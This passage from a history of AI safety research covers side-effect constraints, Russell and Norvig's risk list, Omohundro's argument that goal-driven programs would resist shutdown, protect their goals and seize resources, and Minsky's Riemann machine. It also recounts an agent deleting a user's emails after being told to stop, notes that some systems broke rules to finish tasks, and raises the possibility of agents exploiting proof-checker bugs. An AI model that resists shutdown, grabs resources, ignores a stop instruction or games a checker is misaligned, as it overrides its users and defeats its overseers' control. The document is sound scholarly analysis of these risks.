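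Users still wanted guarantees that would hold even if the designers had chosen some numbers badly. Pynadath and Tambe therefore added four types of safety constraint that let people forbid or require particular actions and states. Their algorithm applies these constraints before it compares rewards, and they proved that it obeys them. Weld and Etzioni had treated constraints and utility functions as alternatives, but Pynadath and Tambe used both, with rewards for everyday trade-offs and constraints for things the agent must never do.

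A proof of this kind depends on the accuracy of the model behind it. If the designers leave out a possible result, the algorithm treats it as impossible. When the results of actions are uncertain, strict bans on certain results also face Clarke's objection to the first law, that almost any action carries some risk.

### Why few researchers followed

Eight years after the call to arms, Gordon, who now published as Gordon-Spears, reviewed the field at a workshop. Her paper, *Asimov's Laws* (Gordon-Spears, 2003), has 15 references. One is Asimov's story, four are her own papers, and four come from a single AAAI workshop on safe learning agents in 2002. A busy research area would have produced a longer list, though the list is only a rough measure because authors choose what to cite. Later in the decade, *Asimovian Multiagents*, by Schurr, Varakantham and colleagues, applied the laws to teams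 of people and agents. Tambe was again an author, together with Barbara Grosz.

This line of research was better represented on the AAAI panel of 2008–2009. Etzioni, Gordon (by then Diana Spears) and Tambe were members, as was Grosz. Horvitz probably had this work in mind when he later mentioned modern, formal versions of Asimov's laws.

No one involved seems to have written about why so few others joined in, but there are some likely reasons. There were few agents to protect people from. Gordon-Spears wrote that commercial and military decision-makers often expressed concern about fully autonomous agents and distrusted anything intelligent outside human control. Their distrust supports Weld and Etzioni's prediction that people would reject unsafe agents, but it also explains why the work was not urgent, since customers who distrusted an agent could do without one.

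The association with Asimov may not have helped either. In *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong*, Singer (2009) quoted Rodney Brooks as saying that his company's robots did not follow the laws because he could not build the laws into them. For a web page called *The 3 Laws of Robotics*, a researcher at the University of Memphis asked colleagues whether anyone could implement the laws. Douglas Blank of Bryn Mawr College replied that most robots could not even recognise a person as a person, which was the easiest concept they would need. Both objections apply to Asimov's wording but not to Weld and Etzioni's version, which an agent can follow without any concept of a person or of harm.

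The methods also did not carry over to the neural networks that became dominant after 2012. Weld and Etzioni's method needed a written description of what every action does, and Gordon's needed a plan with a manageable number of explicit states, neither of which a neural network provides.

### Later work on side effects

In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues, most of them at Google and OpenAI, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The first problem on their list was the same one under a new name, "avoiding negative side effects". Their example was a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. They wanted a method that would keep the robot from doing this even if nobody had told it to avoid vases.

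In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed penalising an agent for making states of the world harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. Breaking a vase, for example, is penalised because the vase can't be restored. Weld and Etzioni had noticed that tidying up is easy when actions are reversible, and the newer method uses reversibility to measure harm. Weld and Etzioni also compared the world with its starting state, which works if nothing else is changing. When other people are active, however, that comparison gives an agent a reason to undo or prevent what they do, so the newer method compares the world with what would have happened without the agent's actions. The penalty removes the need for a list, but designers must still decide how heavily to weigh it, since users want some irreversible actions, such as deleting junk.

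Other researchers stayed closer to the original constraints. *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, by Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, continued work on agents that plan under uncertainty within explicit ethical limits, much as Pynadath and Tambe's agents did. The idea that agents could refuse also returned. Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”* described small humanoid robots that reason about whether a spoken command is safe before carrying it out.

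By 2025, researchers could attempt the general question that Weld and Etzioni had avoided. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) tested whether large AI models could judge if an instruction was undesirable from a picture and a description of the situation. Some models received a "constitution", a set of written rules. The best combination of model and constitution agreed with people's judgements 84.3% of the time. Such a model can recognise harms that nobody listed, which no dont-disturb constraint can do, but it offers no proof and would still be wrong in about one case in six.

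Etzioni later updated his rules, which the robotics site Robohub compared with Asimov's. Under the new rules, an AI system would be subject to every law that applies to its human operator, would have to disclose that it is not human, and could not pass on confidential information without permission. These rules put much of the responsibility on the people who run the system.

The prediction that society would reject agents without credible safeguards has not come true so far. People now give agents access to their files and email without anything like the 1994 guarantees, even though one agent deleted more than 200 of its user's emails after she told it to stop, according to Built In's *Is It Safe to Let Agents Run Amok?* Some researchers would still prefer that society reject such agents. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues that the risks to people grow as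 they hand over more control, and that developers should keep some control in human hands.

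## The view that success itself could be dangerous

Weld and Etzioni worried about agents that might delete the wrong files. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Peter Norvig, later a director of research at Google, raised the broader question of what would happen if AI research achieved its goals. They did so in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook. *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI*, a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an independent group concerned with AI risk, reports that 1,200 universities used the book.

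### From a closing question to a list of risks

The first edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, published in 1995, ended with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?" Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the textbook, traced the idea in *Human Compatible* (2019) to David Lodge's novel *Small World*. In the novel, a young literary theorist asks a panel of leading figures what follows if everyone agrees with them. The question dismays them because they have been more concerned with combat than with truth. Russell thought someone could ask the leading figures in AI much the same question.

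Russell and Norvig treated the question lightly in 1995. They wrote that intelligent computers are clearly more useful than unintelligent ones, "so why worry?" They also mentioned the suggestion by Moravec and another futurist, Edward Fredkin, that humanity's own preservation might seem less important once it had created higher intelligences, and commented, "Something to think about, anyway." *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, a set of slides by Russell from about twenty years later, reproduces both passages. The danger in the Moravec passage is that people might accept their own replacement. The separate danger of a machine pursuing a badly chosen goal became prominent in the book only later.

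In the second edition, in 2003, Russell and Norvig added a section on the ethics and risks of developing AI, with a list of six risks. They kept the list in the third edition, which appeared in 2009, but replaced a risk about privacy with a broader one about misuse. The 2009 list reads:

- People might lose their jobs to automation.
- They might have too much leisure time, or too little.
- They might lose their sense of being unique.
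- Someone might use AI systems for undesirable ends.
- AI systems might make it harder to hold anyone accountable.
- The success of AI might mean the end of the human race.

The blog post *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook* reports that the 2009 edition gave one or two paragraphs to each of the first five risks and three and a half pages to the end of the human race.

### Three sources of risk

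Russell and Norvig asked whether an AI system is more dangerous than ordinary software and discussed three things that could go wrong.

One risk is that an AI system wrongly estimates the state of the world. A missile defence system might detect an attack that isn't happening and launch a counterattack that kills billions. Russell and Norvig did not think this risk was unique to AI, because a human officer could make the same mistake. They recommended designing the whole system with enough checks to catch a single bad estimate.

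Another is a wrong utility function. Their example is a machine designed to minimise human suffering, which it adds up over time. If sₜ is the amount of suffering in year t, the machine tries to make this score as high as possible:

U = −(s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + …)

Suppose a machine is designed to minimize total human suffering. If people would suffer one unit a year for the next thousand years, leaving them alone would result in 1,000 units. Killing everyone would cause 50 units in the first year and none afterwards. Even if the machine could cut suffering to a tenth, the total would be 100 units, twice as much as from killing everyone. Russell and Norvig remarked that people always find a way to suffer, even in paradise, so the best decision by this measure is to end the human race as soon as possible.

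This machine has an accurate picture of the world and reasons correctly, but its designers gave no value to people being alive. Russell later made the general point on a slide that if designers omit some of the things people value, the best policy for the machine often pushes those things to extremes.

This risk is partly specific to AI. Governments and companies also pursue badly chosen targets, but the people who carry out the orders usually know that nobody meant them literally. Russell and Norvig hoped that a robot smart enough to work out how to end the human race would also be smart enough to see that nobody had intended this, but a machine could understand what its designers meant and still maximise the objective they wrote.

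The risk they considered most serious, and unique to AI, is that a system's learning might gradually turn it into something with unintended behaviour. Gordon had studied a small version of this problem, in which an agent changes its plan after someone has checked it. Russell and Norvig were concerned with changes to the goals themselves, and they saw a dilemma:

- If the goals are fixed, they also fix the errors of the people who wrote them. A very powerful agent built in 1800 with the morals of its time would now be fighting to bring back slavery and take the vote away from women.
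- If the goals can change, they may change badly. A machine might read that people think it moral to kill annoying insects, partly because insect brains are so primitive, and conclude that it may kill people for the same reason.

For a solution, Russell and Norvig turned to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, who had argued that designers should build in a desire not to harm people from the start and expect their own designs to be flawed. They described the task as one of mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested agents produce a good overall result, but they offered no method for doing it. One reader who commented on the blog post suspected that Russell and Norvig had either misunderstood Yudkowsky or quietly disagreed with him.

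They also supported this third risk less well than the one about utility functions. They introduced it by quoting Good on the intelligence explosion, but Good's argument is about how capable machines would become and gives no reason to think their goals would drift. The insect example helps readers imagine such drift but doesn't show how likely it is.

### A chess program and a theorem

Russell and Norvig ended the discussion with two machines whose goals sound harmless. The first came from a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who argued that even a program built to play chess could endanger society. His reasoning, applied to a program that wants only to win as many games as it can, goes like this:

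1. If someone switches the program off, it wins no more games. It therefore has a reason to prevent that.
2. If someone gives it a different goal, it will win fewer games in future. It therefore has a reason to protect the goal it has.
3. With more computers, or the money to buy them, it would find better moves. It therefore has a reason to acquire them, whoever owns them now.

Hardly anything in these steps depends on chess, so Omohundro expected the same behaviour from systems with almost any goal.

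Deep Blue had none of these inclinations, although its only goal was to win. It could consider only chess moves, and its calculations did not represent a power switch or a bank account. Omohundro's argument applies to a program that knows about the world beyond the board and can act in it. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, judged his claims much better as a warning of what general AI systems could do than as a statement of what they necessarily would do. They also thought the claims worked very well as an idealised model for making other predictions.

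The second machine, Minsky's, has to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that certain points connected with the distribution of prime numbers all lie on one line. It takes over the Earth's resources to build more powerful supercomputers for the job. In later versions the machine takes even more. LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* describes it as converting all the matter in the solar system into computing material, and says the idea possibly originated with Minsky.

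Minsky's machine becomes dangerous because it gives weight to nothing except the proof. This is true even though a theorem needs proving only once, so the machine might be expected to stop, whereas there is always another game of chess to win. Suppose it has a 99% chance of success with its own computers and a 99.1% chance if it uses everybody else's as well. A mathematician would not consider the second option, but this machine would accept any harm to others for the extra tenth of a percentage point.

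Both examples therefore assume an agent that pursues one goal without limit, values nothing else, and has no budget and no rule against taking what belongs to others. If designers add such a rule, as Weld and Etzioni proposed, or if the agent settles for a reasonable chance of success, the conclusion no longer follows.

Russell and Norvig concluded that even a program for playing chess or proving theorems needs safeguards if it can learn and alter itself. This is good advice, but neither example depends on self-alteration, because a fixed program with the wrong goal and enough freedom to act would pose the same danger.

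### The proof of November 2026

Minsky's example has since become partly testable. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checking programs had accepted it.

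The work looked little like Minsky's story. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which Alpöge described how he steered the two of them towards combining two ideas from a simpler setting, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a journalist's description of months of repeated, expert-guided work. A person chose the problem and the direction, and nobody has reported that Claude tried to obtain computers it had not been given.

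An earlier attempt came closer to what Minsky had in mind. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how an employee who was not a mathematician told an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematics to it. Claude tried 650 ideas without success. When told to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. The employee mostly sent encouragement, such as "believe in yourself". Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but it did prove that at least 67.2% of the points lie on the line, up from 41.6%. It then offered to write a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check the result.

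A machine whose only goal was the proof would not have needed encouragement and would have had no reason to stop at a related result. Claude doubted its own chances, which was, if anything, the opposite fault.

Minsky was right that hard mathematics would create a large demand for computing. According to OpenAI's account, summarised in Shepherd's *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI* (2026), the company ran roughly 10,000 agents at once for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem. Companies that wanted the result supplied the computers, so the machines did not have to seize them. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) noted that Alpöge had not disclosed how many computers were supplied for the Riemann proof.

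Mathematicians also had a more modest version of the textbook's worry about wrong utility functions. If an agent's goal is to make a checking program accept its proof, it can either prove the theorem or find a bug in the checker. Breitner (2026), who had just written a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, reported in *Riemann con leche* that he had not yet seen an agent exploit such bugs unless someone asked it to. The Lean community still took the possibility seriously and ran its checks on an inert copy of the proof that no malicious code could reach. This took about a day and is a good example of the safeguards that Russell and Norvig had recommended.

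The proof refutes the strong claim that any machine able to prove the Riemann hypothesis would grab resources to do it. Armstrong and his co-authors had already advised against reading Omohundro that way. The proof does not refute the conditional argument about agents that pursue a single goal without limit, because Claude is not such an agent. Its makers trained it first on human writing and then to help people, and Alpöge worked alongside it. One system's good behavior also doesn't show that others will behave well, and some have broken rules to complete a task.

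Commentators drew opposite lessons from the proof. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, thought it lucky that AI capable of superhuman research had arrived before AI with broad autonomy in the world, because it could help make later systems safe. One reader replied that this is comforting only if a lasting solution exists. Häggström (2026), a mathematician, wrote in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that the proof frightened him because he thought skill at mathematics has much in common with skill at AI research. He recalled that Andrew Sutherland of MIT had said in 2024 that an AI able to prove the hypothesis was "not one I'd want to meet".

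The two readings are compatible, because Snider's evidence is about how Claude behaved and Häggström's is about how capable it has become. Minsky's example combined behavior and capability, since his machine became dangerous while trying to solve the problem. In 2026 the ability came without the takeover, but it remains unknown what a machine with that ability and a worse goal would do.

### What the profession did with the warning

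The third edition appeared in the same year as the AAAI panel's report. Horvitz and Selman did not mention Good in the report, but students could read his argument in the field's own textbook. Neither Russell nor Norvig was on the panel.

Outsiders seem to have been most pleased with the 2009 edition. MIRI welcomed the "mainstream academic exposure" for its work, and one commenter on the blog post called it the biggest boost to the subject's legitimacy he could think of. It is hard to find any effect on researchers.

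The book's structure may help to explain this. The three and a half pages are in chapter 26 of 27, in a volume of more than 1,100 pages, so an instructor could teach search, planning, probability and learning without reaching them. The earlier chapters also teach students to build agents that maximise whatever utility function someone supplies, and a student could learn to do that well without reading that the function itself might be the problem.

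Russell himself did not act on the argument at first, which may also help explain why it did not move his readers. He wrote in 2019 that the 1995 section had pointed to good and bad outcomes but reached no firm conclusions. By the time of the third edition, he recalled, many people had begun to consider that superhuman AI might be a bad thing, but they were mostly outsiders. He was convinced only by 2013, about four years after setting out the three sources of risk, that the issue belonged in the mainstream and might be the most important one facing humanity.

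This is a recollection from after Russell had become the best-known advocate of the view he describes reaching. But it is not flattering to him, and it fits the offhand tone of the 1995 text. His slides suggest what had changed by about 2014. They list accelerating progress, including in deep learning, and the billions that small improvements were worth once a technology such as speech recognition became good enough to use. He still wrote that few AI researchers believed superintelligence was imminent.

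In 2013 Russell organised a panel on the effects of AI at IJCAI, the conference where members of the AAAI panel had given their briefing four years earlier. MIRI lists the other speakers as Henry Kautz, a former AAAI president; Joanna Bryson, who worked on AI and its ethics at the University of Bath; Anders Sandberg, who had criticised Moravec's hardware estimate; and Sebastian Thrun, a member of the 2009 panel. This time the organiser, Russell, was himself worried, and most of the speakers held ordinary academic or industrial posts.

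That November, Russell first tried out his ideas on the public at an art gallery in south London, where most of the audience were retired. He asked them to imagine that a superior alien civilisation had announced it would arrive in thirty to fifty years. People would panic, he said, yet the response to the expected arrival of superintelligent AI had been "underwhelming". In later slides, he told colleagues that their field might be "running blindfolded" towards the biggest event in human history.

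The textbook changed more slowly. Until the fourth edition, in 2020, Russell and Norvig assumed from the outset that designers can give a machine the right objective. In that edition they dropped the assumption and told students that a machine may have to remain uncertain about what people want.

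## The dispute over military robots

Computer scientists had disagreed since the 1980s about one of Russell and Norvig's examples, a missile defence system that responds to a false alarm. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called for a shield against nuclear missiles, and the project became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Its software would have had to detect an attack, tell warheads from decoys and aim weapons at the warheads, with little time for anyone to intervene.

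An American group called Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) opposed the Strategic Defense Initiative and other military AI projects. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) traces the group to a 1981 mailing list at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory, where researchers discussed their fear of nuclear war. Members debated whether to call such weapons wrong or only to explain why they would not work. In public they mostly gave technical reasons, because they could speak about those as experts.

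David Parnas made the technical case in the most detail. He had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years and had no general objection to weapons research, but in June 1985 he resigned from a panel advising the SDI office. Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, argued that nobody could ever trust the software:

- Programmers would have to make assumptions about enemy missiles and decoys, and the enemy could change these on the day of the battle.
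- Nobody could test the system under realistic conditions before a nuclear war.
- The war would be over before anyone could find and correct a mistake.

Parnas did not expect AI to help. Engineers built rule-based programs by adding a rule whenever the old ones failed, so nobody could predict when a program would fail next. He did not expect mathematical proof to help either, because the proofs he had seen covered programs of fewer than 500 lines and nobody could write a reliable description of what the SDI software had to do.

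In a letter that July, John McCarthy (1985) accused the critics of speaking beyond their competence to support a political cause. He pointed out that AT&T's telephone switching program had 50 million lines of code, compared with an estimated 6 to 10 million for SDI, and had worked from the moment the company turned it on. This comparison does not answer Parnas's point about the enemy, because telephone callers do not try to defeat the network. The network was also not completely reliable, since a single programming error disrupted AT&T's long-distance service for nine hours in January 1990.

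Military agencies had provided most of the funding for American AI research since about 1960, according to *Computing, research, and war*. In 1983 they added the $600 million Strategic Computing Program, which was supposed to produce a driverless land vehicle, an assistant for pilots and a system for managing battles. In *Robots and Ethics*, a 2010 interview, Bekey recalled receiving several large Defense Department grants as a roboticist in the 1990s. He was pleased to be able to support his students but became increasingly uncomfortable with work on military robots.

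### The case for robots that obey the laws of war

The best-known defence of autonomous weapons came from Ronald Arkin, who ran the mobile robot laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology. From 2006 to 2009 the US Army's research office paid him to study whether a robot could use lethal force within the laws of war. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin assumed that wars would continue and that armies would eventually use autonomous robots in them. He did not expect the robots to behave perfectly, but he was convinced that they could behave better than soldiers.

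Arkin gave several reasons. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when unsure of a target. It could have better sensors than a person and combine information from more sources. It would feel no fear or anger. It could also avoid fitting new information to an existing belief, a habit that may have contributed to the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In a mixed unit, a robot could report soldiers who broke the rules, and its presence alone might discourage violations.

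Arkin's evidence about soldiers came from a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by the Army's surgeon general. About 10% reported mistreating noncombatants, which included hitting or kicking them or needlessly damaging their property. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines thought that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect, and 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not say they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant.

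These figures show that soldiers often fall short, but Arkin had no comparable figures for robots. The survey linked misconduct to anger after a friend's death, which a robot would not feel, but a robot might make mistakes that soldiers rarely make, such as taking a farmer with a spade for a gunman. Some of the advantages he listed do not require autonomy. For example, a remote-controlled robot can also wait before firing, because nobody is inside it.

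Arkin also listed reasons why people kill civilians in war, including revenge, ethnic cleansing and forcing a population to obey. He wrote that such thinking is alien to AI. But governments and commanders order some of these killings, and a robot without such motives could still carry out the orders. His argument therefore works best for an army that wants to obey the law but struggles to get its soldiers to do so.

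### The ethical governor

Arkin's laboratory designed a program called the ethical governor to keep a robot within the law. The name comes from the device that James Watt used to keep a steam engine within safe limits. The governor sits between the program that decides what the robot should do and the machinery that does it. If the first program proposes an attack, the governor takes these steps:

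1. It turns data from the sensors and the mission plan into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a hospital".
2. It compares them with a list of prohibitions, which come from the laws of war and the rules for the mission. If any prohibition applies, it blocks the attack.
3. It checks whether the mission rules require an attack on this kind of target. If they do not, it blocks the attack as well.
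4. It searches through the available weapons and the positions from which the robot could release them, looking for a combination that would destroy the target with the least other damage.
5. If the damage would still be too great for a target of that importance, it blocks the attack.

Let F be the set of prohibitions, O the set of obligations to attack, D(a) the expected damage from attack a to anything but the target, and L(m) the most damage that planners allow for a target of military importance m. The governor permits attack a only if all three conditions hold:

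- no prohibition in F applies to a
- at least one obligation in O applies to a
- D(a) ≤ L(m)

The prohibitions override the robot's goal, much as Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb constraints do. Arkin's team also let operators turn constraints off, although changing the stored laws of war required two-key permission.

The team tested the governor on a simulated aircraft. In one test, the aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral, in a zone where it was allowed to attack. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as protected cultural property. The test resembled a real case from 2006, when American forces in Afghanistan did not fire on a large group of Taliban fighters at a funeral.

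In the other test, the target was a convoy near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The aircraft's large bomb had a 90% chance of destroying the convoy, compared with 20% for its missile, but could hurt civilians up to 2,000 feet away. The governor found a release point that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. It permitted the attack because planners had allowed some civilian harm for a target of that importance.

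These tests show that a program can apply coded rules consistently when it has the right facts. The simulator supplied those facts, including which people were enemy soldiers, and the team called accurate recognition of targets a major assumption. Weld and Etzioni's softbot had also needed correct knowledge of its starting state, but a mistake about a person is much worse than one about a file. For the demonstration, the team invented the damage limits and the figures for each weapon. On a real mission, someone would have to decide how many civilian lives a target was worth, and the governor would only apply that decision.

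In *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, Arkin (2009) described two further prototypes. One advised operators about their responsibility before a mission, and the other used a model of guilt to change a robot's later behaviour. He told Hyman, a technology writer, that he had received little or no feedback after handing in the project. Arkin listed recognising targets and translating treaties into usable code among the "daunting problems remaining". He later supported a moratorium on autonomous weapons while researchers worked on these problems, but not a permanent ban.

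### Four objections

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, argued that robots could not tell civilians from fighters. Sensors might detect a person, and perhaps a metal object in their hand, but the law has no definition of a civilian that a programmer could use. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines civilians mainly as people who are not combatants. When fighters wear no uniform, a soldier has to judge what people are doing and why, and whether they are trying to surrender. Sharkey also doubted that anyone could calculate the balance between military gain and civilian harm, which is what the governor's damage limits were supposed to do.

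In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, asked who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime. He ruled out three candidates. The programmers might have warned the army of the machine's limits, and could not predict everything it would do. The commanding officer had not chosen the target. The machine could not suffer, so nobody could punish it. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death.

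The obvious reply to Sparrow is that an officer who releases a weapon without knowing whom it will attack is responsible for taking that risk. This seems right for a fairly simple weapon, which does more or less what its makers designed it to do. It is less clear that a commander should take all the blame for the kind of machine Sparrow had in mind, which makes its own decisions, more as a soldier does. His argument is therefore weakest for the simpler weapons, which armies were most likely to get first.

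Peter Asaro, a philosopher at the New School in New York, was concerned with the decision to go to war. The prospect of dead soldiers makes governments hesitate, so a country that could send robots instead might fight wars it would otherwise have avoided. The same is true of remote-controlled weapons, so keeping a person at the controls would not remove this danger.

Jürgen Altmann, a physicist at the Technical University of Dortmund who had studied arms control, expected an arms race. He thought two hostile forces of fast, automatic weapons stationed close together could start a war by accident. If one side's machines misread a movement or a fault as an attack, they might fire before any officer understood what was happening. Robots that obeyed every law of war would not remove this danger, because it comes from speed and from the way the two forces interact.

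As in CPSR, some of these objections were technical and others moral. Better sensors and software could in principle resolve much of Sharkey's objection, but they would do little about Altmann's and might make Asaro's more serious.

### ICRAC and the professional bodies

The four critics founded ICRAC in Sheffield in September 2009. They wanted governments to discuss a ban on autonomous weapons, limits on the range and weapons of remote-controlled systems, and a rule against putting nuclear weapons on unmanned vehicles. In September 2010 they held a workshop in Berlin with specialists in arms control, law, robotics and military affairs. Most participants endorsed a statement that machines should not decide on the use of force and that a person must be accountable for every such decision.

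*Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (Dabringer 2010) contains interviews with all four founders and with Arkin. John Canning, a US Navy engineer, co-wrote the first chapter. He had suggested a compromise in which machines could attack weapons on their own but would need a person's permission to attack people. This would make targets easier to recognize, since a tank looks much the same wherever it is, but it would not protect a crew trying to surrender or a family living next to the tank.

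EURON, the European robotics network, covered the subject before the main exchange between Arkin and his critics. Its *Roboethics Roadmap* (Veruggio, 2006) drew on contributions from more than 50 people and listed arguments that both sides would later use. The benefits it listed for military robots included unemotional behaviour that might be "potentially more ethical than humans". The problems included robots' inability to cope with the complexity of a battlefield, the unpredictability of machines that learn, and the difficulty of deciding who was liable. The roadmap recommended public debate, critical thinking among roboticists on military projects, and working groups on compliance with international rules, but it did not recommend a ban.

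The AAAI panel doubted that people would lose control of machines on a large scale. But its members agreed that robots able to kill autonomously already existed or soon would, according to a July 2009 report in The New York Times.

### What roboticists, soldiers and the public thought

Arkin's Army contract also paid for a 2007 online survey, which he and Moshkina reported in *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*. They asked about three ways of fighting: with human soldiers, with robots that a soldier controls, and with robots that decide for themselves when to use lethal force. They varied the order of the questions in case it affected the answers. Of 517 respondents, 430 gave answers complete enough to use. Of these, 234 had experience in robotics research, 127 in the military and 69 in policymaking, and some belonged to more than one of these groups. The other 116 counted as the general public.

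The first three columns of percentages below give the share of each group that accepted each way of fighting, averaged over several situations in which it might kill people. The last column gives the share who thought robots would make wars easier to start.

| Group | Human soldier | Robot under a soldier's control | Autonomous robot | Wars easier to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roboticists | 65% | 54% | 31% | 67% |
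| Military | 79% | 70% | 44% | 62% |
| Policymakers | 81% | 71% | 45% | 61% |
| Public | 64% | 49% | 25% | 74% |
| Everyone | 68% | 56% | 33% | 69% |

All four groups accepted autonomous robots least, and most people in each group shared Asaro's worry. Acceptance also depended on the job. Across all groups, 85% of respondents would use an autonomous robot for reconnaissance but only 30% for crowd control, where it would meet many civilians.

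Asked about a fatal error by an autonomous robot, 77% of survey respondents held senior officers significantly responsible, 71% the designer and 41% the robot itself. Most people therefore blamed somebody, but Sparrow had asked whether such blame would be fair, which a survey cannot settle.

On another question, 59% thought a robot should be able to refuse an order it found unethical. Moshkina and Arkin took this to mean that ethical behaviour might matter more to people than human control. This result is uncomfortable for anyone worried about loss of control, because such a robot could mistakenly refuse an ethical order.

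The sample has serious limits. Moshkina and Arkin recruited roboticists through professional newsletters and conferences, and other participants through discussion groups, press articles and Arkin's own talks. The participants were volunteers, and only 11% were women. The researchers wrote to 268 state legislators, but only 13 replied. Moshkina and Arkin thought the roboticists were the only group representative enough for statistical tests.

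Two features of the survey probably made autonomous robots look more acceptable than they were. Many of the people who quit the survey did so at the questions about where to use soldiers and robots, and Moshkina and Arkin attributed this to discomfort with the subject. The questions about acceptance also assumed that robots would follow the same laws of war as soldiers. Sharkey's main objection was that robots could not do this, and the survey does not measure how many people would have accepted them if they had agreed with him. Even assuming that robots would follow these laws, most roboticists did not accept autonomous robots that take human life.

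### The forecasts and what armies built

In 2000 the US Congress set a goal that a third of the armed forces' deep-strike aircraft, which attack far behind enemy lines, would be unmanned by 2010, and a third of their ground combat vehicles by 2015. The essay that Georgia Tech published called this a mandate, but the forces missed both targets by a wide margin. Their unmanned aircraft increased from 167 in 2001 to more than 7,000 in 2010, according to Dabringer, but most were small and used for surveillance. The armed Predators and Reapers were not deep-strike aircraft, and people fired their weapons by remote control. On the ground, the Army cancelled its main programme for unmanned combat vehicles in 2009, and its tanks still had crews in 2015. It did use thousands of robots in Iraq to deal with bombs.

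The AAAI panel was right that weapons able to kill autonomously already existed. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into it without a person approving the particular target. The Harpy fits Canning's idea of a machine that attacks other machines, but it also shows the idea's weakness, because it can't tell whether the radar is on the roof of a hospital.

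Later weapons could attack a wider range of targets. United Nations investigators reported in 2021 that forces allied with Libya's government had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones against retreating fighters the year before. The manufacturer had designed the drones to attack without a data link to an operator, but the investigators did not establish that any drone had chosen and killed a person on its own.

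In Ukraine, the main reason for giving drones more autonomy has been radio jamming. Often, a pilot selects a target on a screen, and the drone follows the target for the last few hundred metres even if it loses the signal. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, reported in 2025 that such guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. A person still chooses the target, so the result is weak evidence about whether a drone could be trusted to choose one.

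Sharkey's view of target recognition has held up in part. Since 2012, deep learning has made programs very good at recognising objects, and a cheap drone can now pick out a tank, but a person's legal status is much harder to recognise. In 2024 Israeli intelligence officers told *+972 Magazine* that a program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that the army knew the program was wrong in about 10% of cases. Officers said they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving an attack. The army denied that it used AI to identify militants and said that analysts checked each target.

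People approved the attacks, so Lavender was not an autonomous weapon. But an officer with 20 seconds has little chance of finding a mistake, so human approval does not guarantee much judgement. The Berlin statement demands that someone be accountable for each decision, which is easier to achieve than making sure that person really decides.

### Rules since 2012

On 21 November 2012 the US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, its first general policy on autonomous weapons. The directive required designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It did not define "appropriate" or ban autonomous weapons, but it required senior officials to review many of them before development and again before use. It also required realistic testing, which Parnas had thought impossible for SDI. The department revised the directive in January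 2023 and kept the requirement for human judgment.

Human Rights Watch had called for a ban two days before the first version appeared. In April 2013 it joined ICRAC and other organisations in launching the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Governments began discussing the subject in Geneva the following year, under a treaty on conventional weapons. The treaty requires decisions by consensus, so a few military powers could block a ban that most other governments wanted.

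The UN's secretary-general asked governments to agree on a binding treaty by 2026. In December 2024 the General Assembly, where a majority is enough, voted 166 to three for further talks on autonomous weapons, with 15 abstentions. A similar resolution passed in committee in November 2025 by 156 votes to five, with the United States and Russia among those against. The Geneva negotiators had until a review conference in November 2026 to propose the elements of an agreement. Even if that conference adopted a protocol, 20 countries would have to accept it before it took effect, so 2026 will end without a treaty on autonomous weapons in force.

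AI companies have meanwhile had to set their own limits. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, in which the company helped the Pentagon analyse drone video. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but dropped that promise in February 2025.
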